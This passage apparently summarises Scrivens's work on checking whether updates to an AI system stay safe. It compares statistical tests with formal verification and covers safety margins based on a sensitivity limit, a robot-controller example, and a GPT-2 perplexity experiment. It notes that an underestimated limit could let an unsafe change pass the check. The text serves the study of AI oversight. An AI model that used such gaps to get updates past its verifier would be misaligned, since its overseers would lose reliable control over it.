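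Scrivens lists other exceptions. An ordinary test may be good enough for short runs. With a separation of 1 and a total risk of 1, it could accept about 9 out of 100 safe updates. The theorem also may not apply directly when the possible changes are discrete rather than continuous, as the edits to prompts and tools in TRUST seem to be.

### The case for formal verification

A correct proof has no error rate, so a million correct proofs carry no more statistical risk than one. Proofs also don't need new test records for each update, and they cover every case within their stated scope, including cases too rare to appear in a test.

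Scrivens's main example starts from a controller already shown to be safe, such as one that steers a robot past obstacles. Let m be the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios, and let L be a limit on how far its path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. Any update that changes the parameters by less than m/L is then safe in those scenarios. If m is 2 metres and L is 4 metres per unit, the verifier accepts every change smaller than 0.5. Checking this takes one distance calculation and no simulation.

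Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, allowing changes to about 147,000 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested beyond it, which means the verifier would reject many safe updates.

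This result is weaker than a proof because Scrivens estimated L from 100 random trials, then multiplied the estimate by five as a precaution. If the model is more sensitive in some untested direction, an unsafe change could pass. The 50 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Scrivens replies that engineers can improve or prove a limit on L, while a test with overlapping scores can reach a zero error rate only by rejecting everything. For models with at most about 17,000 adjustable parameters, Scrivens reports limits derived mathematically instead of from trials.

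Proving that perplexity stays low is also far from proving that an agent won't harm anyone, which would require a precise definition of harm. No matter how many updates the verifier accepts, the model stays within a fixed distance of the original. To move it further, developers would have to establish the safety margin again around a new starting point.
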